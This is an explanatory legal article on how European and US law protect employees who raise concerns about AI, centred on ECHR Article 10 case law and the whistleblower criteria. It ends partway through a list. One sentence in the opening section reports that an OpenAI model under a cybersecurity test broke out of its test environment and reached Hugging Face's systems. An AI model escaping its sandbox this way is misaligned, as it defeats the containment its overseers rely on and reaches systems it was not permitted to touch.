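# Legal protection of employees who speak out about AI concerns

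## Why employees speak out about AI, and the laws that bear on it

Employees who warn about AI that their employer builds or uses may lose their jobs, face lawsuits or forfeit money they have already earned. In Europe, the European Convention on Human Rights, European Union law, and each country's constitution and employment statutes limit how employers may retaliate. In the United States, a patchwork of federal and state laws provides some of the same protection. These laws protect only some statements, made to some recipients, under certain conditions. Judges developed many of those conditions in cases about nursing homes, prosecutors' offices and accounting firms.

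On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, among them Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ramana Kumar, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that this was not enough for their industry. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and two at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

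The signers argued that AI companies have a great deal of unpublished information about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The companies, they said, have only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public, and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, the signers reasoned, but confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the company itself. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, TIME reported.

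The letter contains four demands:

1. A company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, nor punish critics by holding back financial benefits they have already earned.
2. It should set up a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former staff can reach its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It should let staff raise concerns about risks openly, including with the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
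4. It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

With their last demand, the signers conceded that employees should try an adequate anonymous process first once one exists. Until then, they said, employees should remain free to go to the public.

Kokotajlo's own departure from OpenAI lay behind the demand about criticism. In the opinion article *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount that he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticizing the employer even if the criticism reveals nothing confidential. Press coverage, not a court, made OpenAI back down. Disputes have continued since. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a product launch,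 though the company says her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal.

The letter's central legal complaint is that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worry AI staff are not illegal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested, came to much the same view, drawing on an earlier survey of whistleblower laws in several jurisdictions. It gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be plainly risky and still break no law. Sayidali and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and told the government,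 it is unclear whether American law would have protected that employee.

The complaint fits American law better than European law. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), a case about an employee of the accounting firm PwC who leaked clients' lawful tax arrangements to the press, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a whistleblower may reveal legal but reprehensible conduct, according to the court's *Guide on Business and Human Rights* (2026). EU whistleblower legislation is narrower because it covers only breaches of EU law in listed areas. A European employee worried about a lawful but dangerous model may therefore have a human rights argument but no claim under the EU legislation.

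### Three kinds of speech

A researcher who tells her manager that the company skipped a safety test is raising a concern inside the company. If she sends the test records to a regulator or a newspaper, she is disclosing inside information. A colleague who signs a public petition against selling the company's models to armed forces is stating an opinion, without revealing anything secret. Courts ask different questions about each of these acts, though all three may anger the employer equally.

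Courts look most favourably on concerns raised inside the company. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 10 Whistle-blowing* (2026) describes the company's own hierarchy as in principle the best channel, since an employee who uses it can serve the public interest without being disloyal. Employees can still lose their jobs for internal criticism. In *Mehmet Tahir Dede v. Türkiye* (2024), a bank had dismissed an employee for an email to human resources staff that criticised a senior executive's management methods. The Turkish courts accepted that the email had disturbed the peace of the workplace. The European Court faulted them for not looking closely enough at what the email contained, what harm it could have done and how severe the penalty was.

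Whistleblowing centres on the disclosure of inside information. The Court has never adopted a fixed definition of a whistleblower, but it refers to one that the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, recommended in 2014. It covers anyone who reports or discloses a threat or harm to the public interest that they learned of through a working relationship. That includes internal reports, though the hard cases arise when information leaves the company. Employees receive special protection because they belong to a small group who know what is going on and are therefore best placed to raise the alarm. The protection is conditional, and the Court applies six criteria, including which channel the employee chose and whether the information was authentic.

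An employee who voices an opinion or protests usually reveals no secret, so the dispute is about whether the words or their tone went beyond what an employer has to tolerate. The European Court of Human Rights' guide treats general criticism of a company separately from whistleblowing but notes that the boundary is not always clear. A single statement can be both. In *Balenović v. Croatia* (2010), which the Court's *Whistleblowers and freedom to impart and to receive information* (2024) summarises, an employee of the national oil company criticised its business policy in the press, disclosed inside information and accused managers of fraud. She lost her job, and the Court rejected her complaint as manifestly ill-founded. An AI engineer who opposes a military contract in an interview, and mentions an unpublished detail of it to make the point, has likewise moved from protest into disclosure.

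### Which law binds whom

The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty that binds 46 states, all members of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union and larger. Britain and Switzerland are parties. Russia ceased to be one in September 2022, and the United States cannot join because only Council of Europe members may sign. The Convention protects anyone within the jurisdiction of a state that is a party, which usually means on its territory, regardless of nationality. An American engineer in a London or Zurich office can therefore rely on it just as a local colleague can.

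Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone freedom of expression, including the freedom to hold opinions and to "receive and impart information and ideas". Its second paragraph permits restrictions that meet three conditions. The restriction must have a basis in law. It must pursue one of the aims listed in the article, which include national security, public safety, "the protection of the reputation or rights of others" and preventing the disclosure of information received in confidence. It must also be "necessary in a democratic society", which in practice means proportionate to that aim, and this third condition decides most employment cases.

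An employee cannot sue a company in the European Court of Human Rights, because the parties to the Convention are states. The Court's *Questions & Answers* explicitly rules out complaints against commercial companies. The Convention reaches private workplaces indirectly, through a state's "positive obligation" to protect a right against private parties as well as to respect it itself. In *Palomo Sánchez and Others v. Spain* (2011), an industrial bakery had dismissed delivery workers over an offensive cartoon and articles in a union newsletter, and the Spanish courts had upheld the dismissals. The Court explained that Spain would be responsible if its courts had failed to secure the workers' freedom of expression, even though the state had not dismissed them itself. It held, by twelve votes to five, that the Spanish courts had not failed to do so.

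EU law binds the union's 27 member states, which do not include Britain or Switzerland. Its two main forms are directives and regulations. A directive, such as the Whistleblower Directive (Directive (EU) 2019/1937), requires each state to pass national legislation that achieves a given result. A regulation, such as the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), applies to companies directly, without national legislation. Bommasani and colleagues note that the AI Act's whistleblower provisions build on the Whistleblower Directive.

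An employee's claim begins with national constitutions and employment statutes. A labour court can declare a dismissal void under a national statute, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg cannot do. National courts must also interpret their own law to give full effect to the Convention, so an employee can rely on Article 10 before a local employment judge without going to Strasbourg.

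### From a dismissal to Strasbourg

*Heinisch v. Germany* (2011) shows the whole route and involves all three kinds of speech. Brigitte Heinisch was a geriatric nurse in a Berlin nursing home run by Vivantes, a company mostly owned by the state of Berlin. From January 2003, she and her colleagues repeatedly told management that staff shortages were harming patients' care. In December 2004, after management rejected a final letter from her lawyer, the lawyer filed a criminal complaint accusing Vivantes of fraud. The company first gave her notice because of repeated illness. Her supporters and trade union then issued a polemical leaflet attacking this dismissal and mentioning the criminal complaint, which Vivantes had not known about. On 9 February 2005, the company dismissed her without notice.

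Germany had no general whistleblower statute at the time. The judges had to apply an article of the Civil Code that allows instant dismissal for a "compelling reason", and the Unfair Dismissal Act, which forbids dismissals without social justification. They read both in the light of the constitution. The case then went through four German courts:

- In August 2005 the Berlin Labour Court found for Heinisch. It looked at the leaflet and held that freedom of expression covered it, polemical as it was.
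- In March 2006 the Labour Court of Appeal reversed that judgment. It looked at the criminal complaint instead, called it frivolous and disproportionate, and found a breach of her duty of loyalty.
- In June 2007 the Federal Labour Court refused to let her appeal further.
- In December 2007 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to take the case, without giving detailed reasons.

Heinisch could turn to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg only after this, because applicants must first use every national remedy that could put things right and raise the substance of their Convention complaint in those proceedings. She applied on 9 June 2008, just inside the six months then allowed. The limit is now four months from the final national decision, according to the Court's *Practical guide on admissibility criteria* (2026), so the same application would be too late today. On 21 July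 2011, nearly six and a half years after her dismissal, the Court held that Germany had violated Article 10 because its courts had not fairly balanced her freedom of expression against her employer's reputation.

Heinisch's success was unusual, because the Court rejects the great majority of applications as inadmissible. If it finds a violation, it can order the state to pay compensation and costs, but it cannot quash the national judgment. Most employees benefit from such a ruling when a national judge applies it in a later case, in time to save their job.

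### The duty of loyalty

The Berlin appeal judges ruled against Heinisch because of a duty that every employee in Europe owes in some form, which the Strasbourg Court calls "loyalty, reserve and discretion". Roughly, employees should not work against their employer, should criticise with restraint and should keep confidences. The duty is stronger for civil servants, but the Court had no doubt in *Heinisch* that it exists in private companies too. In practice, it mainly means that an employee should normally go first to a superior or another competent body, and to the public only as a last resort, where anything else is clearly impracticable.

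Employers have good reasons to insist on confidentiality. The Court said in *Palomo Sánchez* that working relations depend on mutual trust. A company that expects its staff to publish internal discussions will soon exclude them from those discussions. AI companies also hold material that is valuable and sometimes dangerous. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, are an obvious target for thieves. Publishing a description of an unrepaired flaw can help an attacker before it helps anyone else, which is why Bommasani and colleagues want advance notice to go to those who can fix such flaws. The signers of the 2024 letter accepted part of the case for confidentiality when they exempted trade secrets from their demand for open criticism.

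Employees can also be wrong. In *Bathellier v. France* (2010), a worker at the energy utility EDF-GDF wrote to the prefect, the state's local representative, that the electricity network was dilapidated and a danger to the public. The utility dismissed him, and the Court rejected his complaint, partly because he had exaggerated, mixed in personal matters, and bypassed his superiors without a convincing explanation. AI staff run a particular risk here because experts disagree about how likely the gravest harms are, and a warning about a model that has not yet hurt anyone is a forecast, which the employee can support with evidence but seldom prove.

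The Court weighs all this against the employee's dependence on the employer for a living. In *Palomo Sánchez*, it said that the duty of loyalty is not "absolute" and does not subject the worker to the employer's interests. An honest mistake does not forfeit protection either. Heinisch won her case even though prosecutors had twice dropped the investigation she prompted. Germany's Federal Labour Court had gone further in 2003, when it held that an employee who has pointed out an unlawful practice no longer owes loyalty on that matter if the employer does nothing about it. That ruling is of limited use for AI because it covers only unlawful practices. A researcher whose employer persists in something dangerous but legal still owes loyalty, and has to persuade a court that the public's interest in knowing outweighs that duty.

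## When human rights law protects an employee who criticises the employer

When an employee calls the company reckless, protests against a contract or mocks a manager without disclosing inside information, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether national courts let the employer punish the words more severely than the employer's legitimate interests could justify. It does not apply its six criteria for whistleblowers in these cases. The answer depends on facts about the words, the speaker, the harm and the penalty, and several states have lost because their judges never looked into those facts.

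### How the right reaches a private employer

Bernardo Fuentes Bobo had directed programmes for the Spanish broadcaster TVE since 1971. In December 1992, TVE cancelled his morning show and gave him no other work, but still required him to put in his daily hours. In October 1993, as thousands of staff protested against job cuts and mismanagement, he co-wrote a newspaper article that likened TVE's premises to a concentration camp. TVE began disciplinary proceedings and later suspended him. In two live interviews on a private radio station, he agreed with a presenter who spoke of "leeches" at TVE, and he said, in cruder words, that some managers did not give a damn about the staff. TVE dismissed him in April 1994 without compensation.

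In *Fuentes Bobo v. Spain* (2000), Spain's government argued that the state had no part in the dismissal because TVE operated as a company under private law. The Court disagreed and held that Article 10 also applies to employment under private law, where the state can have a positive obligation to protect freedom of expression. It therefore treated the dismissal as an interference with Fuentes Bobo's freedom of expression for which Spain was responsible.

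In later cases the Court has instead asked whether the national courts failed in that obligation. This makes little practical difference, because the Court said in *Palomo Sánchez and Others v. Spain* (2011), the case of the bakery workers and their union newsletter, that similar principles govern both approaches. Either way, it looks for a fair balance between the competing interests and leaves national authorities some room to judge for themselves, called a "margin of appreciation". In practice, the Court decides whether a national judge should have annulled the dismissal.

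### Law, aim and necessity

The Court then turns to the three conditions in the article's second paragraph. The punishment needs a basis in law that is clear enough for employees to foresee what could get them dismissed. Most employers can point to a broad misconduct clause in a labour code. In *Fuentes Bobo*, both sides accepted that Spain's Workers' Statute, which allows dismissal for verbal offences against the employer, met this condition. A vaguer rule is easier to challenge. In *Melike v. Turkey* (2021), the employer relied on a collective agreement that punished disturbing the peace of the workplace for ideological or political ends. A Turkish free speech association told the Court that the national authorities had applied this rule more broadly than anyone could have predicted. The Court found a violation on other grounds and did not decide the point.

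The restriction must also pursue a legitimate aim. Protecting "the reputation or rights of others" covers most of the aims an employer would cite, including protecting the honour of managers and colleagues. In *Dede v. Türkiye* (2024), the Court accepted that it also covers the employer's own interests in the workplace.

Finally, the restriction must be necessary. It must meet a "pressing social need", the penalty must be proportionate to the aim, and the national authorities must have given "relevant and sufficient" reasons. How strictly the Court checks this depends on the subject. The Court leaves little room for restrictions on political speech or debate about matters of public interest, as it repeated in *Melike*, and such speech keeps this protection even if its tone is somewhat hostile. National authorities have much more latitude to restrict commercial speech. If national judges have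 already weighed speech against reputation by the Court's own standards, the Court needs strong reasons to overrule them.

### The four factors

Csaba Herbai worked on pay and staffing at a Hungarian bank. In January 2011 he and a co-founder started a website for human resources specialists. His profile said he worked for a large domestic bank but did not name it. The site carried an article by his co-founder on human resources strategy and one by Herbai on how a new flat income tax might affect bonuses. The bank's code of ethics forbade staff to publish anything about how the bank worked, and the bank dismissed him in February.

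Hungary's highest ordinary court, the Kúria, upheld the dismissal on the ground that the employee could have endangered the bank's interests. The Constitutional Court held that specialists' discussions of their work had no clear link to public affairs, so the constitutional right to free speech did not cover them at all.

In *Herbai v. Hungary* (2019), the European Court unanimously found a violation. Herbai had not been trying to uncover wrongdoing, so the Court did not apply the whistleblower case law. Instead, it weighed the nature of the speech, the author's motives, the damage to the employer and the severity of the sanction.

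The Court rejected the Constitutional Court's reasoning about the nature of the speech. Employees' speech does not have to contribute to a public debate to fall within Article 10, which also covers professional comment. This matters for AI researchers, because much of their public speech is discussion of methods and results with other specialists. However, the Court recalled from an earlier Slovak case that remarks a public servant makes as part of official duties, outside any public debate, may not engage freedom of expression at all.

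Speech on matters of public interest gets stronger protection, even when it is rude and says very little. Selma Melike, a contract cleaner for the education authorities in the Turkish city of Adana, was dismissed in 2016 for clicking "like" under other people's Facebook posts. One post accused teachers and imams of raping pupils, others attacked state repression or called for protest, and another insulted a religious leader over a sexist remark. The European Court of Human Rights held that a "like" is a common form of expression online and that the posts clearly concerned matters of general interest.

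Employees who speak out because of a personal grievance, personal antagonism or the hope of financial or other gain have a weaker claim to a high level of protection. The Hungarian courts had found no such motive in Herbai's case, so the Court accepted that he wanted to share knowledge.

On damage, the Court accepted that a bank needs some control over its staff, especially when they publish on the subject of their job. It also accepted the Hungarian rule that an employer may act before any disruption shows. But the possibility of harm was not enough on its own, and neither the bank nor the Kúria had tried to explain how two general articles could have hurt the business.

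Under *Melike*, it also matters how many people saw the post, whether the employee wrote it, shared it or merely approved of it, and whether anyone at work would take notice because of who the employee is. Some of the posts Melike liked had drawn only about a dozen likes. The Court thought that Melike, a cleaner, was unlikely to have much influence on pupils, parents or teachers, and the Turkish authorities had not established whether any of them could see what she had liked. Six to nine months passed before the authorities opened proceedings, and they pointed to no incident in that time.

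Dismissal is the heaviest penalty most employers can impose, and the Court expects someone to have considered a lighter one, but in *Herbai* nobody had done so. In *Melike*, the employee was dismissed immediately without compensation, and the Court called this penalty extremely severe in view of her age and her long service, which dated back to 1996.

The Court has not said how much weight each factor carries, or whether a strong showing on one can make up for a weak showing on another. Employers and employees therefore cannot be sure in advance which posts the law protects.

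### Insults and union speech

Offensive language is what most often weakens an employee's case, but an employee who has used it can still win. The Court agreed with the Spanish judges that Fuentes Bobo had been offensive and said that this would have justified a sanction, but it found dismissal too severe. He had spoken during a labour dispute and a heated public debate about a public broadcaster. The presenters had used the offensive terms before he did, and on live radio he had no chance to rephrase or withdraw them. Nobody had sued for defamation. TVE had imposed the maximum penalty on a man of his age and seniority when milder ones were available.

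Two of the seven judges dissented, chiefly because the dismissal followed earlier sanctions. TVE had reprimanded him for his working hours and suspended him over the article and a pamphlet in which he threatened to organise noisy serenades outside managers' homes. The dissenters thought that an employee who carries on after repeated sanctions has less reason to call the last one excessive.

The workers in *Palomo Sánchez* had planned their insults. They had founded a small union and had just won part of a claim for unpaid wages, in which two colleagues had testified for the company. The cover of the union's newsletter showed the human resources manager receiving sexual favours while the two colleagues waited their turn to provide them, and articles inside accused the two of selling out the other workers. The union put the newsletter on its noticeboard at the company.

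The majority in Strasbourg distinguished criticism from insult. They accepted that a labour dispute was of general interest, at least to the company's own workers, but this did not excuse the cartoon. The workers had written calmly and deliberately. Their targets were private individuals, who have to tolerate less criticism than politicians or public officials, and the newsletter attacked them for giving evidence more than it advanced the union's demands. The Spanish courts had examined all of this in detail, and the Court concluded that dismissal was not "manifestly disproportionate".

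Union membership made surprisingly little difference. Article 11 of the Convention protects the right to form and join trade unions, and the Court interpreted Article 10 in light of it. The Court said that a union that cannot speak freely loses an essential means of action, so states must ensure that disproportionate penalties do not deter union representatives from defending members' interests. Management must also allow representatives to distribute union publications. But the Court found that the company had punished the workers for the newsletter's content, not for belonging to the union. As evidence, it cited two other workers who stayed in the union. A Spanish court had held their dismissals unlawful because they had been on sick leave when the newsletter came out.

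Five judges dissented because they thought the majority had mentioned the union's role but then disregarded it. They argued that a union acts as a watchdog for workers much as the press does for the public, and should have similar latitude. The cartoon was vulgar and tasteless, but it satirised colleagues' behaviour in an industrial dispute, not their private lives. As in *Fuentes Bobo*, nobody had sued. The dissenters have a point about consistency, because both employers had imposed the heaviest penalty available, dismissal without compensation. The two cases differ in the spontaneity of the words, the public role of the people insulted and the care that the Spanish judges took.

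Article 11 probably helps AI staff most when a union campaigns on matters close to its members' work, such as whether they can refuse a military project or must release a model under unsafe deadlines. The Court relied on international labour standards under which union publications should mainly deal with members' interests and labour questions. A union leaflet on whether AI could cause a catastrophe is further from those subjects, although the ordinary protection for speech on matters of public interest would still cover it.

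### Judgments since 2024

Mehmet Tahir Dede was an IT engineer at Takasbank, a bank that settles trades for Turkey's financial markets. The bank had cut his allowances for language skills and public transport, and his complaints to managers had changed nothing. In December 2016 he emailed human resources staff a mock comparison between the management principles of Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, and those of the chairman of the Istanbul stock exchange, which was the bank's main shareholder. He implied that the chairman crept in by the back door like a fugitive and hired his friends. The next day the bank decided to dismiss him.

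The Court found the email provocative and somewhat offensive, but not gratuitously insulting. Sarcasm is meant to provoke, and vulgar or harsh wording may be only a matter of style. The email had gone only to the human resources team and a deputy director. The Turkish appeal judges had not identified what disturbance the email caused or which expressions went too far, and nobody had considered a lighter penalty.

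Eight months later the Court decided *Aghajanyan v. Armenia*. The director of a chemical factory had dismissed a senior employee in 2010 over a newspaper interview about pollution, damage to health, and workplace safety. The Armenian courts held that he had revealed commercial secrets, including production capacities, experiments and salaries. The case therefore borders on whistleblowing. Voorhoof (2024), in *European Court of Human Rights: Aghajanyan v. Armenia*, reports that the Court unanimously found a violation, because the national judges had never weighed the employee's duty of loyalty against the public's interest in the subject and had ignored his earlier attempts to raise the problems with his superiors. Voorhoof's list of factors from the judgment includes two that are absent from *Herbai*: whether the statements were true, and whether the employee could have raised the matter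 effectively inside the company.

These judgments confirm the existing test and make it harder for national courts to apply it carelessly. Like *Herbai* and *Melike*, they went against the state largely because its judges had not examined the words, the harm or the alternatives to dismissal. The Court did not rule out dismissal for such an email or interview, and a better reasoned national judgment upholding a dismissal might survive, as the Spanish ones did in *Palomo Sánchez*.

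The Court has not become more tolerant of abuse. In *Miladze v. Georgia*, which did not involve employment, it upheld a fine for a viral TikTok video about transport policy in Tbilisi. Brussels Signal's *European Court of Human Rights rules vulgar online insults against officials* (2026) reports that the Court stressed the aggressive, sexually explicit insults and the wide use of the platform. An employee who insults managers in those terms before a large audience should not expect more sympathy.

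### What the two European charters add on dismissal

Article 10 helps only when an employer has punished speech. Article 24 of the revised European Social Charter of 1996, a separate Council of Europe treaty on social rights, requires a valid reason for every dismissal, connected with the worker's capacity or conduct or with the needs of the business. Workers dismissed without one have a right to adequate compensation or other appropriate relief, and to appeal to an impartial body. An appendix lists reasons that never count as valid, including union membership, political opinion and filing a complaint against the employer over an alleged breach of the law. An engineer dismissed for opposing arms contracts might well invoke political opinion, but it is less clear whether a belief that AI development is reckless counts as one.

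Article 24 is hard to enforce. The European Committee of Social Rights supervises the Charter, but individuals cannot complain to it. Unions and certain other organisations can, but only against states that have accepted the complaints procedure. States may also choose which articles to accept. Britain has not ratified the revised Charter, and Switzerland has ratified neither version. France has accepted Article 24, but its highest civil court held in 2022 that an employee cannot rely on it directly against a private employer.

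National judges can apply the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights directly, but only when the member state is implementing EU law. Article 11 of the Charter protects free expression at least as strongly as the Convention does, and Article 30 gives every worker a right to protection against unjustified dismissal. The EU has no general law on individual dismissals, so in *Nisttahuz Poclava* (2015) its Court of Justice declined to apply Article 30 to a Spanish dismissal. The Charter will therefore usually not apply when a researcher is dismissed for an opinion, but it does apply when she is dismissed for a report that the EU's Whistleblower Directive covers.

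### A researcher's post about AI risk

Suppose a researcher in the European office of an AI company posts under her own name that her employer is moving too fast and that AI may kill many people. She mentions no colleague, unreleased model or internal document. The company dismisses her the next day for disloyalty, and the national courts uphold the dismissal. The company can easily cite a rule on misconduct and its interest in protecting its reputation, so the argument will be about whether the dismissal was proportionate.

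On the nature of the speech, she can argue that a risk to many lives is among the subjects that matter most to the public, and that the Court allows very little restriction of debate on such subjects. Her post is an opinion and a forecast, not a statement of fact. The company will answer that "too fast" is an accusation against a particular business, and that readers will assume an insider has evidence she is not sharing. She would then need some factual basis for the remark, ideally from public material. If she relies on internal documents, the test for whistleblowers applies.

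Her motives will look good if she has held the same view for years and gains nothing by stating it. The company will look for evidence of a refused promotion, a feud with her manager or a job offer from a competitor. It will have a stronger case if she posted to promote a book or a rival firm.

The company's strongest argument is the damage the post could cause. Melike won partly because few people would notice a cleaner's "likes", but people listen to an AI researcher on AI. The researcher also wrote the post herself, it is about her field of work, and it may reach journalists, customers and investors within hours. Under *Herbai*, the company must still explain what harm it fears and how the post could cause it. A lost contract or a team that can no longer work with her would be evidence. General embarrassment would not help the company much, especially if its own executives have warned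 in public that AI could be catastrophic.

The speed of the dismissal counts heavily against the company. It could first have warned her or asked her to add that she was speaking only for herself. The company may reply that the penalty is less harsh than it looks because a researcher with her skills will soon find other work, unlike a long-serving employee in her fifties. That argument has some force, but it does not explain why the company tried nothing milder.

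She should win on these facts if the national judges relied on loyalty alone, and she would have a good chance even if they had reasoned more carefully. A civil post on a grave public question is very different from the cartoon in *Palomo Sánchez*. Small changes to the facts could reverse the result. If she had called a named manager a murderer, her post would have been closer to an insult. And if the company had first given her a written warning, explained how the post had harmed it and dismissed her only after several more posts, she would find it much harder to show that dismissal was excessive.

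## The six criteria for whistleblowers at the European Court of Human Rights

An employee who passes inside information to a regulator or a newspaper has usually breached a duty to keep it confidential. The European Court of Human Rights may still hold that the punishment violated the employee's freedom of expression. It considers six criteria:

1. whether the employee could have used another channel
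2. whether the information was authentic
3. whether the employee acted in good faith
4. how strong the public interest in the information was
5. how much harm the disclosure did
6. how severe the sanction was

The Court examines the six criteria one by one, without ranking them, and then judges the case as a whole, as it explained in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). An employee who fails badly on just one criterion can still lose.

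### The two leaks that shaped the test

The criteria come from *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja ran the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. In 2002 prosecutors were investigating four police officers for illegally detaining and mistreating suspects. The officers wrote to leading politicians to ask for protection. The deputy speaker of parliament forwarded their letter to the Prosecutor General and asked in a note whether the Deputy Prosecutor General was "fighting crime or the police". The prosecutors later dropped the case.

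In January 2003 Moldova's president urged law enforcement officers to ignore political pressure. A few days later Guja sent a newspaper the deputy speaker's note, along with a letter showing that one of the four officers already had a conviction for using violence to extract a confession. The office dismissed a prosecutor it suspected of supplying the letters. Guja wrote that the prosecutor had not been his source and that he himself should bear any responsibility, and the office dismissed Guja too. The Moldovan courts upheld his dismissal, but the European Court unanimously found a violation of Article 10 and awarded him €10,000 in damages. In 2018 the Court ruled against Moldova again for retaliating against him (Weber, *Court rules on retaliation against Moldavian whistleblower*).

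Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for PwC, which obtained favourable tax agreements for multinational companies. An auditor copied 45,000 pages of confidential documents just before leaving the firm in 2010 and later gave them to a television journalist. After the first broadcast, in May 2012, Halet offered the journalist more documents. He handed over sixteen, including fourteen clients' tax returns. PwC dismissed him, and a criminal court fined him and gave him a nine-month suspended prison sentence.

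The Luxembourg appeal court reduced Halet's sentence to a fine of €1,000. The judges accepted that he had acted in good faith, that the documents were genuine and that the media had been his only realistic channel. They convicted him because they thought the tax returns added nothing essential or new to the debate, and that the harm to PwC therefore outweighed the public interest. The auditor, whose documents had started that debate, was eventually acquitted of giving them to the journalist.

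A seven-judge chamber in Strasbourg sided with Luxembourg in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2021). Yurttaguel (2024) considers that ruling at odds with the Court's earlier cases, and notes that the Court had never before applied the criteria to a fully private employer. Halet obtained a rehearing before the Grand Chamber, a panel of seventeen judges. On 14 February 2023, the Grand Chamber found a violation by twelve votes to five and awarded him €15,000 plus €40,000 for costs. It also refined the criteria, several of which now favour employees more than they did in 2008.

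### Who counts as a whistleblower

The Court applies the criteria only to people who owe the organisation loyalty or discretion and obtained the information through their work. In *Wojczuk v. Poland* (2021), it refused to treat a civil servant as a whistleblower because he had no privileged access to the information, did not seem to be bound by secrecy and had apparently suffered no consequences at work.

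A whistleblower does not need a formal employment contract. The Grand Chamber in *Halet* said that the actual working relationship is decisive, because anyone who depends on an organisation for work may suffer retaliation from it. A contractor who finds a flaw while testing unreleased models for an AI company can therefore qualify for whistleblower protection. An academic who finds the same flaw in a publicly available model owes the company no loyalty and relies on the ordinary protection for free expression.

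### The channel

The Court still expects employees to report concerns internally first if they can. In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), the case of the Berlin nurse, the German appeal judges had objected that she never asked her employer to investigate fraud before her lawyer reported it to prosecutors. The Strasbourg judges disagreed because she had repeatedly told management about the underlying facts, including poor record-keeping. It did not matter that the word "fraud" first appeared in the criminal complaint. Likewise, an employee with concerns about AI needs to have reported the problem internally, but does not need to have identified the correct legal category.

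Employees can skip internal reporting if it would be futile. Guja had no official procedure to follow and could have complained only to his superiors. The Prosecutor General had known about the deputy speaker's note for about six months and had shown no sign of resisting the pressure. The Court therefore accepted that Guja could go straight to a newspaper.

In *Halet*, the Court listed three situations in which employees may report outside the organisation without first reporting internally: the internal channel is unreliable or ineffective, they are likely to suffer retaliation, or the information concerns the essence of the employer's business. The third applied to Halet. PwC's tax work was legal and was its core business, so he had no wrongdoing to report to his managers. The Court held that where an employer's normal activities are lawful, an employee may turn directly to outsiders, including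 the media "where necessary".

This exception fits an AI researcher who objects to the company's whole purpose, for example because she thinks nobody should build systems more capable than people. Her manager cannot reasonably be expected to close the company in response. The exception fits less well when a company has not followed its own safety policy, since senior managers could correct that.

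### Authenticity

Lothar Gawlik was deputy chief physician at Liechtenstein's only public hospital. In September 2014, after a colleague mentioned an unusual rise in deaths, he searched the hospital's electronic records and found four patients who had died after receiving morphine. He concluded that the chief physician had killed them. He told the head of a parliamentary control committee the same day and filed a criminal complaint two days later. He then reported six more deaths.

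Gawlik knew that the electronic records were incomplete. The paper files, which he could have consulted at any time, showed that the patients were dying and needed morphine for pain or breathing difficulties. Two outside experts, one commissioned by the hospital and one by the investigating judge, found no euthanasia. The hospital dismissed Gawlik without notice.

In *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), the Court unanimously found no violation. It did not doubt that Gawlik had believed his accusation, or that suspected killings in a hospital were of considerable public interest. But whistleblowers must "carefully verify, to the extent permitted by the circumstances," that their information is accurate and reliable. The Court considered that Gawlik could have checked the paper files without much delay, even though he thought lives were at risk. It expected particular care from a senior, highly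 qualified employee making such a serious accusation.

The judgment is strict, and not everyone agreed with it. A Liechtenstein appeal court had ruled for Gawlik, partly because prosecutors had taken his suspicions seriously enough to open an investigation. Whistleblower-Netzwerk's *Abgelehnt* reports that the group and 27 other organisations supported his request for a Grand Chamber hearing, which a panel of judges refused in June 2021. The panel accepts only about 5% of requests, so its refusal was not an endorsement of the judgment.

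Heinisch also made an accusation that prosecutors did not pursue, but she had much better support for it. Inspectors had criticised the nursing home in 2002 and 2003 and had linked poor care to staff shortages. The Court said she could not be expected to predict whether prosecutors would bring charges. The Grand Chamber confirmed in *Halet* that whistleblowers who have diligently checked their information do not lose protection merely because they turn out to be wrong.

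Genuine documents can still mislead. The tax returns in *Halet* and the letters in *Guja* needed little interpretation, but Gawlik drew a false conclusion from genuine but incomplete records. AI test results can mislead in the same way. A worrying score may come from an early version of a model, or from a test without the safeguards that the company added before release. An employee with access to the full results should read them before contacting anyone outside the company. If the company has denied her access, she has a good argument that she checked the information as far as circumstances permitted.

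### Good faith

As in cases of ordinary criticism, a personal grievance or the hope of gain counts against the employee, but the Court does not require purely selfless motives. Heinisch may have hoped for better working conditions for herself, and her criminal complaint was somewhat exaggerated. The Court still accepted that she acted in good faith, partly because she went to prosecutors first and distributed leaflets only after her employer had given her notice.

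In *Langner v. Germany* (2015), by contrast, the European Court of Human Rights declined to treat a municipal housing official as a whistleblower. At a staff meeting, he had accused the deputy mayor of perverting justice in a decision made two years earlier. The deputy mayor was by then planning to dissolve the official's unit, and the German courts found that this plan was the real motive for the accusation.

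The Court considers an employee's belief as well as their motive. In *Soares v. Portugal* (2016), it held that someone who relied on a rumour, with no evidence, had not acted in good faith. For AI staff, the most awkward facts will often be financial or personal, such as a new job at a competitor, a dispute over equity or a recent bad performance review. A long record of worrying about AI should not count against an employee, because it suggests that the concern is sincere.

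### The public interest, and risks that break no law

In 2008 the Court spoke of "illegal conduct or wrongdoing". In *Halet*, it identified three classes of information that can justify a disclosure, in descending order of weight:

- "unlawful acts or practices"
- "reprehensible acts, practices or conduct" that are nevertheless legal
- "a matter that sparks a debate giving rise to controversy" about whether the public interest is being harmed

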